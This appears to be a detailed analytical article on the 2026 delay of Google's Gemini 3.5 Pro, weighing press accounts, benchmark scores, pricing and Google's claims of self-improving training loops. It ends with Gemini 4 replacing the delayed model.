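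Bloomberg spoke to ten current and former employees, Axios to half a dozen and Fortune to four, but some people may have talked to more than one outlet. The accounts agree more on the history than on the model. No DeepMind employee quoted by Axios or Fortune gave a test result for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

Weak coding does not fully explain why Google delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro, since it released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash with the same problem. One difference may be the new model's purpose. Sophia and Singh wrote in *Alphabet's Gemini delay, spending worries loom over earnings* that Google had built it especially to catch up in coding tools and agentic tasks. Customers can accept second-rate coding from a cheap model, but a flagship meant to close the gap with Anthropic would have had little point if it failed to do so.

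Pichai's promise to release the model in June is also odd, because he knew that Google was behind. He may have expected further training to fix the problem within weeks. The change of data in late June, days before the deadline, would fit that explanation.

### Earlier attempts to catch up

Google had been working on the problem for months. In 2025 it paid $2.4 billion for technology and staff from Windsurf, a coding start-up, and then released Antigravity. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google gave coding more of its researchers' time and more computing power from the beginning of 2026.

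By April Google had also set up a coding "strike team" at DeepMind. Android Authority, summarizing a report by The Information, wrote that Sebastian Borgeaud, a research engineer who had previously led pre-training at DeepMind, led the team. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin were also involved. The Information's sources said Google formed the team because DeepMind engineers thought Anthropic's latest coding models were better than Gemini.

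In a memo, Brin urged staff to close the gap in agents and make Google's models the "primary developers" of its code. He described better coding as a step towards AI that can improve itself. On that view, a laboratory that is behind in coding will also fall behind in building its next model, because its researchers have weaker tools.

The Star's *Google's internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report from April, reports that Google barred most employees from using Anthropic's Claude Code for security reasons but allowed exceptions. According to three former employees, the teams with access included some that worked on Gemini.

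Some engineers also resisted, believing that people should write all important code to meet Google's standards, former employees told Bloomberg. They were probably losing the argument. Li's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* quotes Google's figure that AI generated 75% of the company's new code as of April, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving it. But that figure measures how much Google's staff used AI, and is weak evidence of whether Gemini was as good as Claude.

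The strike team had perhaps three months before the June deadline. That is enough time to run some experiments, but not much time to find out what works and build it into a very large model.

### Too little improvement over Flash

At the start of September, The Wall Street Journal gave a different reason for the delay, reporting that Google had discarded internal candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro (checkpoints it was considering for release) because they did not improve enough over Flash. The article was mainly about a new Flash model about to launch, and its sources were anonymous, as Gizmodo's *Right on Cue, Google Is Reportedly on the Verge of Shipping* noted.

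Other outlets reported this in stronger terms. Shao wrote only that Google had discarded candidates, and that its website still listed the model as "coming soon". Android Authority's *Gemini 3.8 Flash could land any day now* (2026) said that Google had reportedly scrapped the model itself, and 华尔街见闻's *Gemini 3.8，明日登场* said that the Pro model had not even kept up with Flash. Discarding candidates does not imply scrapping the model, because Google could still plan to release a later candidate. Neither implies that Pro was worse than Flash, because Google could have rejected it for not being enough of an improvement.

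It is also unclear which version of Flash the Journal's sources meant. In June, the only one to compare with was Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google had released two newer versions by the end of August, so a candidate that looked good enough in June might not have been ten weeks later. This explanation may therefore better explain why the model never came out in the late summer than why it missed its first deadline.

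There was one earlier hint that the model was not very strong. On 9 July the research firm SemiAnalysis told clients that, according to "industry chatter", Gemini 3.5 Pro was roughly at the level of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the previous November. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) published the note a month later in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*. Taken literally, the comparison would make the new model worse than the one it was replacing, because Opus 4.5 was at least nine points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro in Vals AI's runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The people behind the chatter more likely meant a general impression of how the model handled code, and nobody knows who they were or which checkpoint they had seen.

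### Why a larger model can fail to beat a smaller one

A larger model has more parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. This usually helps it store more knowledge and reason better after pre-training. But its skill at long coding jobs depends heavily on later training, especially reinforcement learning. After each round, engineers study the tasks the model failed, change the tasks or the rewards, and run the training again.

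A smaller model can go through this loop more often. The computation needed to produce a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses for it, and a coding task can take many thousands of tokens. A trial on a Pro model therefore needs more computation and usually takes longer.

Google has not published the size of either model, but made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a trial costs four times as much on Pro as on Flash, and a team has enough computing power for twelve trials on Flash or three on Pro. Suppose also that each trial has a 20% chance of finding a useful improvement. The chance of finding at least one is then

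- Flash: 1 − 0.8^12 ≈ 93%
- Pro: 1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 49%

On average, the team would find 2.4 improvements for Flash and 0.6 for Pro. If each improvement adds three points on a coding test, Flash gains 7.2 points and Pro gains 1.8. A Pro model that started six points ahead would end up 0.6 points ahead, and Google would struggle to persuade customers to pay more for it.

In practice the disadvantage is smaller than this, because laboratories often try ideas on a small model before applying them to a large one. But an idea may not work as well at the larger size, and finding out takes an expensive trial on the large model. The large model may also need harder tasks, because it will learn little from the problems that taught Flash to code if it can already solve most of them.

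The Journal's sources described a similar situation at Google. They said Flash takes less computing power to modify, so several research teams can try different approaches at once. 华尔街见闻 adds that if one project failed, another could take over. The May scores are consistent with this account, since Flash had already beaten the larger but older Gemini 3.1 Pro at agentic work.

Ethan Mollick compared Google's trouble with Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 4, two other large models that had disappointed people. Xinzhiyuan's Chinese article *突发叫停！Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌跌入失望陷阱* included his comparison and concluded that the whole industry had reached a plateau because data was running out and larger models were bringing smaller gains. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both released much stronger models in the previous six weeks, so the problem that stopped Google was not industry-wide.

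### Many teams and layers of approval

Bloomberg's sources also blamed the way Google is organized. Google puts its AI into products such as search, maps and YouTube, so several layers of people have a say in preparing a model for release, which can cause delays. One former employee compared getting every department's leaders to move in the same direction to boiling an ocean. Brin and others had pushed for faster work on coding, but two former employees said that competing factions slowed them down.

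Google's coding products were also disorganized. By April the company had Gemini Code Assist, Gemini CLI, AI Studio, Firebase Studio, Jules and Antigravity, and several divisions were promoting AI coding in their own ways. Kathy Korevec, who had overseen Jules before moving to OpenAI, described "smart teams solving similar problems in slightly different ways." Kavukcuoglu was trying to unite Google's internal coding tools under Antigravity.

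Having too many products could make the underlying model worse, even if they all use the same Gemini, most likely by scattering the data Google needs to improve it. If programmers are spread over six tools, each team sees only part of what they do, and nobody has a full record of where the model fails. A company with a single popular product can learn much more from its users. Raj Gajwani, a former Google executive, said in the April report that a company that wins at coding this year gets the raw data it needs "to win at model capability next year".

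Still, Google had the same structure when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Approvals might have delayed the Pro model by some weeks, but they would not explain why the new training data was disappointing.

Siegler thought that bureaucracy was the main problem and that Google had been in a similar position before. After the weak reception of Bard, its first answer to ChatGPT, the company merged its two AI laboratories under one leader and caught up. In 2022 it had declared a "code red", which helped staff bypass the usual layers of management. One employee told Bloomberg that a code red no longer works because the company is now always racing.

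### Competition for computing power

Google makes its own AI chips, called TPUs, and in July it was on track to spend about $190 billion in 2026, much of it on AI. Yet Bloomberg's reports both said that engineers often ran into capacity limits when they tried to use AI tools at work. Google also said on its earnings call that month that supply remained tight. Customers who used its models through its developer service were using about 22 billion tokens per minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier.

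A chip that is answering a customer's request can't be used for training at the same time. Google Cloud also wants chips to rent to other companies. Kan and colleagues argue that the Gemini team and the cloud business fought over computing power and that the cloud business won. They estimate that more than a fifth of the TPUs Google ships between July 2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic, on top of the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic already rents.

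The article is openly pessimistic about Google, giving it zero chance of leading again. The article's estimate also concerns chips that Google had not yet shipped when it missed the June deadline. The rentals are more relevant to the delay, but it is not known whether they took chips away from Gemini 3.5 Pro. The engineers in Bloomberg's report were complaining about access to AI tools for their own work, not about a shortage in training the flagship. A company short of chips would normally protect its most important training run first.

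The shortage of computing power could still have affected the model indirectly, by limiting how many experiments the teams could run. It would also have pushed Google towards Flash. In May, Woo linked Google's emphasis on cheaper coding tools to the shortage.

### The US government

One possible reading of Google's statement is that the model was waiting for official approval. The US government had just restricted the two strongest competing models, and Android Authority's *Google’s next flagship Gemini model reportedly stuck months behind schedule* (2026) reported that Google was discussing model testing and safety standards with officials. According to 凤凰网, the talks also covered Gemini 3.5 Pro's capabilities. Unlike the organizational theories, a government review would explain why Google could release Flash models but not Pro, since the government was concerned about the most powerful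 systems.

But Google did not say that the government had asked it to wait, and the accounts of Bloomberg's report do not attribute the delay to officials. The comparison with OpenAI also gives this theory little support, because GPT-5.6 went from a restricted release to a general one in 13 days. A similar review of Google's model could explain a delay of weeks, but Bloomberg reported a delay of months.

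Safety testing is a normal part of preparing a frontier model, so Google would have had to do some in any case. It may have run alongside the work on coding.

### How the explanations fit together

Weak coding and too little improvement over Flash may describe the same problem. If Google wanted the Pro model mainly for coding, and Flash had already received much of the new coding training, a candidate that coded only slightly better than Flash would fit both descriptions. Scattered teams and scarce chips would then help explain why Google had no better candidate, since both reduce the number of useful experiments.

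The talks with the government are compatible with all of this, unless the model was finished and Google was only waiting for permission. In that case, Google would have had little reason to change the training data in late June.

The reports also came out at different times, and their sources may each have described the problem Google had then. In June, people told Business Insider that Google was collecting feedback from testers. In July, Bloomberg's sources talked about coding, and by September the Journal's sources talked about rejected candidates. This could explain how a delay of a few weeks became one of several months. Google may have tried to improve the model and found that the changes did not help enough, while Flash got better.

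### The rumours of a restart and a launch on 17 July

When Bloomberg's report came out, many people who followed AI leaks were expecting the model to launch the next day. 卜 had put the rumoured date of 17 July in a headline on 6 July. According to Xinzhiyuan, posts on the eve of the report said that "Cappuccino" would launch within 48 hours with a two-million-token context window and a new Deep Think mode, and that it had beaten GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 in internal tests. Xinzhiyuan attributed these claims to various leaks and unnamed insiders.

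In its own summary, Xinzhiyuan then states as fact that Google had scheduled the launch for those 48 hours and suddenly called it off. The better-sourced reports don't support this. Bloomberg reported that the model had been in trouble for weeks, and Google had not announced a launch date. 17 July was also a Friday, and none of the main Gemini models Google had released since November came out on a Friday.

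A mid-July target has slightly better support. Nolan wrote in August that the model had missed its June date and "another mid-July date", but did not say who had set the July date. It could have been an internal target that employees mentioned to Fortune, or the rumoured date, which by then had been in print for a month.

A separate rumour, of unclear origin, was that Google had discarded its work and restarted pre-training. The closest claim in the press was Li's remark that the timing of the data change "suggests that development saw a reset" between the conference and the missed launch. This was Li's own reading of the Bloomberg report, and "reset" could mean much less than restarting pre-training.

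Restarting pre-training means training the model again from random parameters. For a frontier model this usually takes months, and all the later training must then follow. Bloomberg's source said only that Google had updated the data, which it could have done at a later stage of training. The source also knew by 16 July, at most about three weeks after the change, that the results were disappointing. That timing is much more plausible for a round of later training than for a whole new model.

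The two rumours are also almost impossible to reconcile, because a model restarted from scratch in late June could not have been ready on 17 July. People may have confused Gemini 3.5 Pro with its successor, since Google had said publicly by early August that it was already training Gemini 4.

### Alphabet's share price

Alphabet's shares fell on the day of the report, but accounts differ on how far.

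| Source | Reported fall | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Babu | nearly 3% | the fall after the report, at an unstated time |
| The Next Web | more than 3% | not stated |
| 凤凰网 | 3.2% | a low during Thursday |
| Xinzhiyuan | 4.43% | a low after the news |

The two Chinese articles both use a phrase that means "at one point", so neither figure is a closing price, and the other two accounts don't give one. The figures for the day's low conflict. 凤凰网 was summarizing Bloomberg and may have repeated a number from earlier in the session, before the shares fell further. Xinzhiyuan's figure could also include after-hours trading. It is safest to say that the shares lost about 3% after the report and may briefly have been down by more than 4%.

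Siegler put Alphabet's value at $4.2 trillion later that month, which would make a 3% fall worth about $126 billion and a 4.43% fall about $186 billion. Sophia and Singh wrote five days later that the delay had added to an existing worry about whether Alphabet's enormous spending on data centres would pay off, so the fall may not have been a response to the delay alone.

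## July to September 2026: Google ships smaller models instead

On 21 July, five days after Bloomberg's report, Google announced three models, but Gemini 3.5 Pro was not among them. Gemini 3.6 Flash replaced 3.5 Flash as Google's main model for everyday work, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was a smaller, cheaper option. Google did not put the third, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, on general sale because a model that finds security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

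Google wrote in its launch post, *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, that 3.5 Pro was "testing with partners" and would become broadly available "as soon as it's ready". PPC Land names the post's author as Tulsee Doshi, a senior director of product management. The post gave no release month, although Google had promised one in May. Google also said it had started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", for Gemini 4.

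Alphabet held its quarterly earnings call the next day. Pichai spent one sentence of his prepared remarks on the model: "Gemini 3.5 Pro is currently in testing" (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). When analysts from JPMorgan and Barclays asked about the delay, Pichai replied that Google had "clearly frontier models" but needed to improve in coding, according to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*. He also said that new models would arrive at close to a monthly pace.

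Pichai told the analysts that the next generation of frontier models would need "much larger base models", the models produced by pre-training. The Decoder's *Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"* interpreted this as meaning that Google was relying on Gemini 4 to catch up, and that 3.5 Pro was apparently not part of the monthly schedule.

### Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite

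Gemini 3.6 Flash cost $1.50 per million input tokens, the same as 3.5 Flash, and $7.50 per million output tokens, down from $9. There had been complaints that 3.5 Flash used too many tokens, and Artificial Analysis, the independent testing firm, found that 3.6 Flash needed 17% fewer output tokens to complete the Intelligence Index. Together, the lower price and lower token use cut the cost of output by about 31% (1 − 0.83 × 7.50/9.00). The total cost per task fell by only about 15%, from $0.59 to $0.50, probably because the input price had not changed and agents reread a lot of material as they work.

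The new model scored 50 on the index, the same as 3.5 Flash, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026). It did better at professional work and slightly worse on Humanity's Last Exam. It finished the average task in 1.3 minutes, less than half the time 3.5 Flash took.

Google's own results were better, partly because they included tests outside the index. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card, reports a rise from 37% to 49% on DeepSWE, a test of long software jobs. It also reports a rise from 26.6% to 54.0% on MRCR, a long-context test, at one million tokens. Both 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro had failed most of the time at that length.

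The same card shows that Google was behind in coding even among cheap models. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, cost less than 3.6 Flash, at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Luna scored 67% on DeepSWE, and it beat 3.6 Flash on SWE-Bench Pro, 62.7% to 58.7%. Google's model was better than Luna at operating a computer (83.0% to 72.6%) and at finding information in long texts.

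Flash-Lite improved more than the larger Flash model. It scored 36 on the index, 11 points above the previous Flash-Lite, and produced about 350 tokens per second. On SWE-Bench Pro it scored 54.2%, matching Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's flagship from February, at about a fifth of the output price. It scored about 20 points lower than 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Google raised Flash-Lite's price to $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, and the average cost of an index task rose from $0.04 to $0.09.

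Google made Flash Cyber by further training 3.5 Flash to find and fix security flaws. The model works inside CodeMender, Google's security tool, where several copies examine the same software and combine their findings in one report. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) says Google built the model because AI agents were getting better at finding flaws faster than people could fix them. A cheap model suits this work because a company may have millions of lines of code to check.

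### Gemini 3.7 Flash

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in mid-August, about three weeks after 3.6, and this time the index score rose. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) put it at 56, four points above 3.6 Flash and one below GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's middle model.

The gains were largest where Google had been weak. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model scored 65.3% on DeepSWE, up from 48.6%, and 85.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 78.0%. Artificial Analysis also ranked it first on two tests of office work. On one of them, which uses complex questions about spreadsheets and documents, Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 60% of the questions correctly in all five attempts, compared with 54% for Anthropic's much more expensive Claude Opus 5.

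Gemini 3.7 Flash did less well in a test by the developers of Ruby on Rails (2026), a popular framework for building websites. They gave 12 models programming tasks that use the framework, with 63 runs for each model. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 71% of its runs and came tenth. Claude Opus 5 came first with 92%, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 73%. The test covers only one framework. The two-point gap between Gemini and Luna is about one run, but the 21-point gap between Gemini and Opus is far too large to put down to chance.

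Google charged an introductory price of $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens for 3.7 Flash, half the launch price of 3.6 Flash. The price was due to double on 1 January 2027. Artificial Analysis found that the average task in its index cost $0.40, 30% less than with 3.6 Flash at its original price. At the full price, the same task would cost $0.80, about 40% more than with 3.6 Flash, because the new model did more work per task.

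### Gemini 3.8 Flash and the cost of a solved task

Gemini 3.8 Flash followed on 2 September at the same introductory price. Google said in its launch post, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, that the new model "works harder" than 3.7 Flash, taking more reasoning steps and calling tools more often. It advised developers who cared most about efficiency to stay with 3.7.

The best result was on DeepSWE, which Epoch AI, a research group, describes as 113 programming tasks from 91 open-source projects. The test's makers wrote the tasks from scratch, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Every model runs in the same harness and attempts each task four times. The main score is the share of attempts that pass.

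Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort and Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort both passed about 74% of the time, Shao reported. Gemini cost an average of $2.36 per attempt and Opus $11.84. Those averages include failed attempts, which a customer also pays for, so a fairer measure is the cost per solved task:

average cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

- Gemini 3.8 Flash: $2.36 ÷ 0.74 ≈ $3.19
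- Claude Opus 5: $11.84 ÷ 0.74 = $16.00

Each solved task therefore cost about a fifth as much with Gemini as with Opus. If the $2.36 is based on the introductory price, as seems likely, Gemini's cost per solved task will rise to about $6.38 in January. Opus will then cost two and a half times as much as Gemini if its price stays the same.

For a business, the difference can be even smaller, because somebody has to check the code. If checking takes 15 minutes per attempt and the programmer's time costs $80 an hour, each attempt costs $20 more, and a solved task costs about $30 with Gemini and $43 with Opus. Gemini still costs less, but a small difference in success rates would matter much more than it did without the cost of checking. The calculation also assumes that a failed task is worth trying again, though there are some tasks a model can't solve however often it tries.

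That limitation matters here because Gemini did much worse on harder tests. DataNorth's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash & Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* compared Google's own figures for the two models:

| Test | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| Vals Finance Agent v2 | 61.4% | 58.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 19.1% | 51.8% |
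| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 59.0% | 75.4% |

According to DataNorth, Google left the last two rows out of its launch post. The two Terminal-Bench results show why those rows matter. Both models scored near the maximum on version 2.1, so it could barely distinguish them, but Opus solved more than two and a half times as many tasks as Gemini 3.8 Flash on the harder version 4.0. Gemini 3.8 Flash was very good value for tasks like those in DeepSWE, but there was still good reason to pay for Opus for the hardest agentic work.

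Google also released 3.8 Flash Cyber, again only to approved defenders such as governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It scored 47.2% on CWE-Bench, an outside test of repairing security flaws, while the leading frontier model scored 47.8% at a much higher cost. Google said that in internal use, its Chrome security team got 2.6 times as many correct repairs from it as from the best commercial models.

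### Tenth on the index

Despite its result on DeepSWE, 3.8 Flash ranked only tenth on the Artificial Analysis index the day after its release. No Google model ranked higher, although Gemini 3.1 Pro had been first in February. 3.8 Flash scored 59, three points more than 3.7 Flash, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

Much of the three-point gain came from generating more output. The model used 30% more output tokens per task than 3.7 Flash and cost $0.58 instead of $0.40. At medium effort it cost $0.41, almost the same as 3.7 Flash at high effort, and scored 57, about one point higher.

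The table shows how the main Flash models did on the index around the time of each release. The costs for 3.7 and 3.8 Flash use the introductory price.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Index score | Index version | Cost per index task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (retested in July) | $1.50 / $9.00 | 50 | 4.1 | $0.59 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | $1.50 / $7.50 | 50 | 4.1 | $0.50 |
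| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | 56 | 4.1.1 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | 59 | 4.1.1 | $0.58 |

The version column matters because Artificial Analysis changed the index several times in 2026, which can change the score of an unchanged model. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash 55 points. On 16 June the firm introduced version 4.1, with harder agentic tests, and by July the same model scored 50. Comparing the 55 from May with the 56 that 3.7 Flash scored in August would therefore give the misleading impression that Google had gained only one point in three months.

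Artificial Analysis (2026) made a smaller change on 6 August, when it replaced some of the AI models that grade the answers. Most scores moved by less than a point, but 3.6 Flash, which had scored 50 in July, appears as 52 in Google's August table. As a result, 3.7 Flash led 3.6 Flash by four points, rather than the six it would have led by using the July score.

The largest change came in October with version 5.0, when Artificial Analysis replaced several tests with harder ones, according to the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium effort dropped from 57 points at launch to 30, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 36 to 12, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* page, although neither model had become worse. For this reason, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, who keeps his own record of the index, notes the date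 of every set of scores.

Elo ratings on GDPval-AA, the test of professional work, have the same problem. Gemini 3.5 Flash had 1656 points in May and 3.7 Flash had 1525 in August, but these scores can't be compared directly because Artificial Analysis reset the scale in between. On the new scale 3.5 Flash had 1349, so 3.7 Flash was 176 points ahead.

Ranks are safer to compare than scores, but new tests can change ranks too. On 2 September, no model on the index scored higher than 3.8 Flash at a lower cost per task. Two days later Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2 of the index, on which every Google model had a rival that scored higher at a lower cost per task. The firm ranked Google seventh among AI companies, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.AI.

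### The case for putting Flash first

Shipping smaller models may have been a sensible choice for Google. Pichai said on the earnings call that Flash "hits the sweet spot of performance and cost" and that Google could not get enough computing power to meet demand. A company short of computing power can serve more people with a small model than with a large one. It also gains more from improving the small model, because so many people use it.

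Google's products strengthen this argument. More than a billion people a month used AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google's search engine, and most of them paid nothing for it. Google had to cover the cost of every answer from advertising or subscriptions, so a small saving per answer was worth a great deal. Pichai said the cost of an AI Mode response had fallen to its lowest level since launch. The Decoder questioned how much a frontier model still mattered to Google's daily business, though it thought one probably mattered in the race to build human-level AI.

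The market was also moving in this direction. *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (Axios, 2026) described the competition as having shifted from benchmark scores to who could offer the best model at the lowest price, as more customers turned to cheap open models. Google's business was doing well without a new Pro model, with cloud revenue up 82% in a year.

However, this reading doesn't explain why Google had no new flagship. OpenAI sold Sol, its best GPT-5.6 model, alongside the much cheaper Luna, and Anthropic also sold models at several sizes. Google never said it had decided to do without 3.5 Pro, which it promised in May and was still promising in July.

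A shortage of computing power also doesn't easily explain the price cut. A company that cannot meet demand would normally raise its prices, but Google halved them. It may have found a way to run Flash more cheaply, or it may have accepted a lower profit to keep customers who were moving to Anthropic, OpenAI or open models. The second would suggest Google was under pressure even in the part of the market it had supposedly chosen.

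### The case that Google had fallen behind

Alternatively, Google may have shipped Flash models because it had nothing better, a view its competitors encouraged. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, responded to the July releases with "Gemini who?", Axios reported, and repeated the joke in September when Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 overtook every Google model on the index.

Tenth place supports this reading, though less strongly than it might seem, because Google's small models were ranked against other companies' largest ones. 3.8 Flash matched GPT-5.6 Sol at Sol's second-highest effort level, and 59 points was a very good score for a model at that price. But it was still Google's best score, and Google had led the same ranking seven months earlier with a Pro model.

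Pichai's answers on the call also suggest this. He said that Google needed to improve in coding and that larger base models were on the way, but not that it had stopped competing at the frontier. Futurum Group's *Alphabet Q2 FY 2026* reports that when analysts pressed him on whether Gemini was still competitive, he pointed to Flash's use in Google's products, which is good evidence of demand but doesn't answer their question about the frontier.

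The two readings are compatible. Google had strong commercial reasons to improve Flash whatever happened to Pro, and the trouble with Pro left Flash as its only way to show progress. The order of events suggests the strategy was at least partly a response to the delay. In May, Google presented 3.5 Flash as the first of a pair and promised the Pro version for the following month, which it would have had no reason to do if it had planned from the start to compete with small models alone.

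### Did Gemini 3.8 Flash improve itself?

In its launch post for 3.8 Flash, Google also said that "long-running agentic loops designed to recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models" had sped up its Flash releases. Shunyu Yao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the model "one giant leap for RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X.

RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved version does the same. This could make progress very fast, which many researchers hope for and many safety experts fear. This time the agents were working on Gemini itself. According to Shao, Google's earlier claims were narrower. In May it described two agents that improved a game by building and playing it, and in August three agents that helped train a robotics model.

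Google did not explain how the loops worked. In a simple version, one agent could write new training exercises similar to the tasks a model had failed. A second could run a short round of training, and a third could test the result and keep the change if the scores went up. The agents would then start again with the better model. People might still choose the tests, set the goals and approve each change, but Google did not say how much of this they did.

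It is also unclear how much the loops contributed. Google credited the gains to "a number of innovations", including training in cybersecurity, and published no comparison with a version trained without the loops. The scores don't show any acceleration. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for which Google had made no claim about the loops, gained 4 points on the index and almost 17 on DeepSWE. Three weeks later, 3.8 Flash gained 3 points on the index and about 8 on DeepSWE. Gains get harder as scores rise, so the loops may still have helped.

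Google's safety tests are another reason for caution. The company checks whether its models could speed up or automate AI research. It found that 3.7 Flash could do individual coding tasks but could not combine them into a complete research project without human help. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that the new model had no "meaningful new capabilities" in the areas these tests cover. These results don't contradict the claim about loops, since people may have designed the loops and the agents may have run on a different model. But they make it unlikely that 3.8 Flash could have taken over its own development.

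Even if the loops worked well on Flash, they might not have helped with Gemini 3.5 Pro, because they depend on many trials and each trial takes more compute on a larger model. Shao suggested that small models may be easier to improve this way. Google's model cards show that it built 3.6 Flash from 3.5, 3.7 from 3.6 and 3.8 from 3.7, so each release started with the gains of the one before. Over 106 days, these releases raised the DeepSWE score from 37% to 74%.

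Each of those gains also made 3.5 Pro harder to release, since Google had reportedly discarded candidates that did not improve enough on Flash. A 3.5 Pro that scored 60% on DeepSWE would have looked like a big step forward in June, but by September Google was selling a Flash model that scored 74%.

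## Gemini 4 and what became of Gemini 3.5 Pro

By early December 2026, Google had not released Gemini 3.5 Pro or, as far as is publicly known, announced that it had cancelled the model. It instead released Gemini 4, a new generation whose first model, Argon, reached all customers on 13 October.

### How Gemini 3.5 Pro disappeared

In August there were conflicting signs about whether Google still planned to release the model. On 11 August, 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026) relayed a SemiAnalysis report that Google might have shelved 3.5 Pro internally and might start promoting Gemini 4 early to fill the gap, though the headline left out the "might".

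EvoLink's *Gemini 3.5 Pro Release Date* (2026), a guide the AI vendor updated one day later, reported that Google DeepMind still labelled the model "coming soon", but that Google's model catalogue, price list and release notes for developers did not mention it. CometAPI found the same label after the launch of Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August, and Shao still found it on 3 September, apparently the last dated sighting. The label is weak evidence that work was continuing, because a company can easily leave a web page unchanged after dropping a product.

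Customers had to guess at Google's plans. In *Where is Gemini 3.5 pro?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user expected the model "in next two weeks". Another doubted that Google could release anything that did not compete with the latest frontier models and asked, "What would be the point?" The second user did not work at Google, but the guess is close to what The Wall Street Journal reported in September about discarded candidates.

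Gemini 4 then took the place meant for 3.5 Pro. In mid-October, Google's list of models for developers included Argon but not 3.5 Pro. At the end of November, Google Cloud's *Google models* still had no entry for 3.5 Pro. The newest Pro model on both lists was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was still in preview nine months after its launch.

Google was also retiring Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model that 3.5 Pro was supposed to accompany. On 8 October, five days before Argon's release, it began redirecting developers' requests for 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The 3.5 name remained mainly on smaller or specialized products, such as Flash-Lite and a speech-to-text model.

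Google was also retiring its older Pro models. On 1 December, it began redirecting requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the last general-purpose Pro model to get beyond a preview, to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements. Google evidently considered its newest Flash model a good enough replacement for a Pro model from the previous year. Releasebot's copy of the notes from late October to 3 December does not mention 3.5 Pro.

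Google probably didn't just rename Gemini 3.5 Pro as Gemini 4. In July, the company described testing 3.5 Pro and pre-training Gemini 4 as separate projects, according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026).

Google announced Argon 71 days after it first mentioned the Gemini 4 run, which is not long to finish pre-training, do all the later training and test the result. But the run could have started well before Google mentioned it, and Google could have reused training data and methods from 3.5 Pro without reusing the model itself. Google's release notes and model lists do not connect Argon to 3.5 Pro.

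The July screenshot supposedly showed 3.5 Pro beating Claude Fable 5 at drawing a card-payment machine. According to 凤凰网's article, the user who posted it said the model disappeared from Arena after 30 minutes, which left time for only one drawing test. If that is true, the user could not have picked the best of ten attempts, so the win is somewhat better evidence than it first seemed, although it is still only one drawing by a model whose identity nobody confirmed.

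### Departures and new leadership at DeepMind

Google DeepMind also changed its leadership during these months. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that Google released Argon "after months of delays and a leadership shakeup at its DeepMind lab". Reuters does not claim in that sentence that either event caused the other.

Two senior people left Google's AI organization in June, according to Search Engine Journal, which also cited Bloomberg's reporting on worries inside DeepMind about what Google offered businesses that build AI coding tools. Those worries concerned the same weakness that later delayed 3.5 Pro, but they do not show why either person left. The model was not yet late by Google's public schedule in June, so a missed deadline is an unlikely reason, although someone close to the project could have known that it was in trouble.

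Outsiders were quicker to make the connection. The forum user who saw no point in an uncompetitive release also blamed "corporate bean counters" and wondered why employees would not "jump ship", but this was speculation without inside knowledge. The employees who spoke to Axios in July described the reverse, with low morale delaying the models. Both could be true, since people may leave a struggling project and their departure may make its problems worse.

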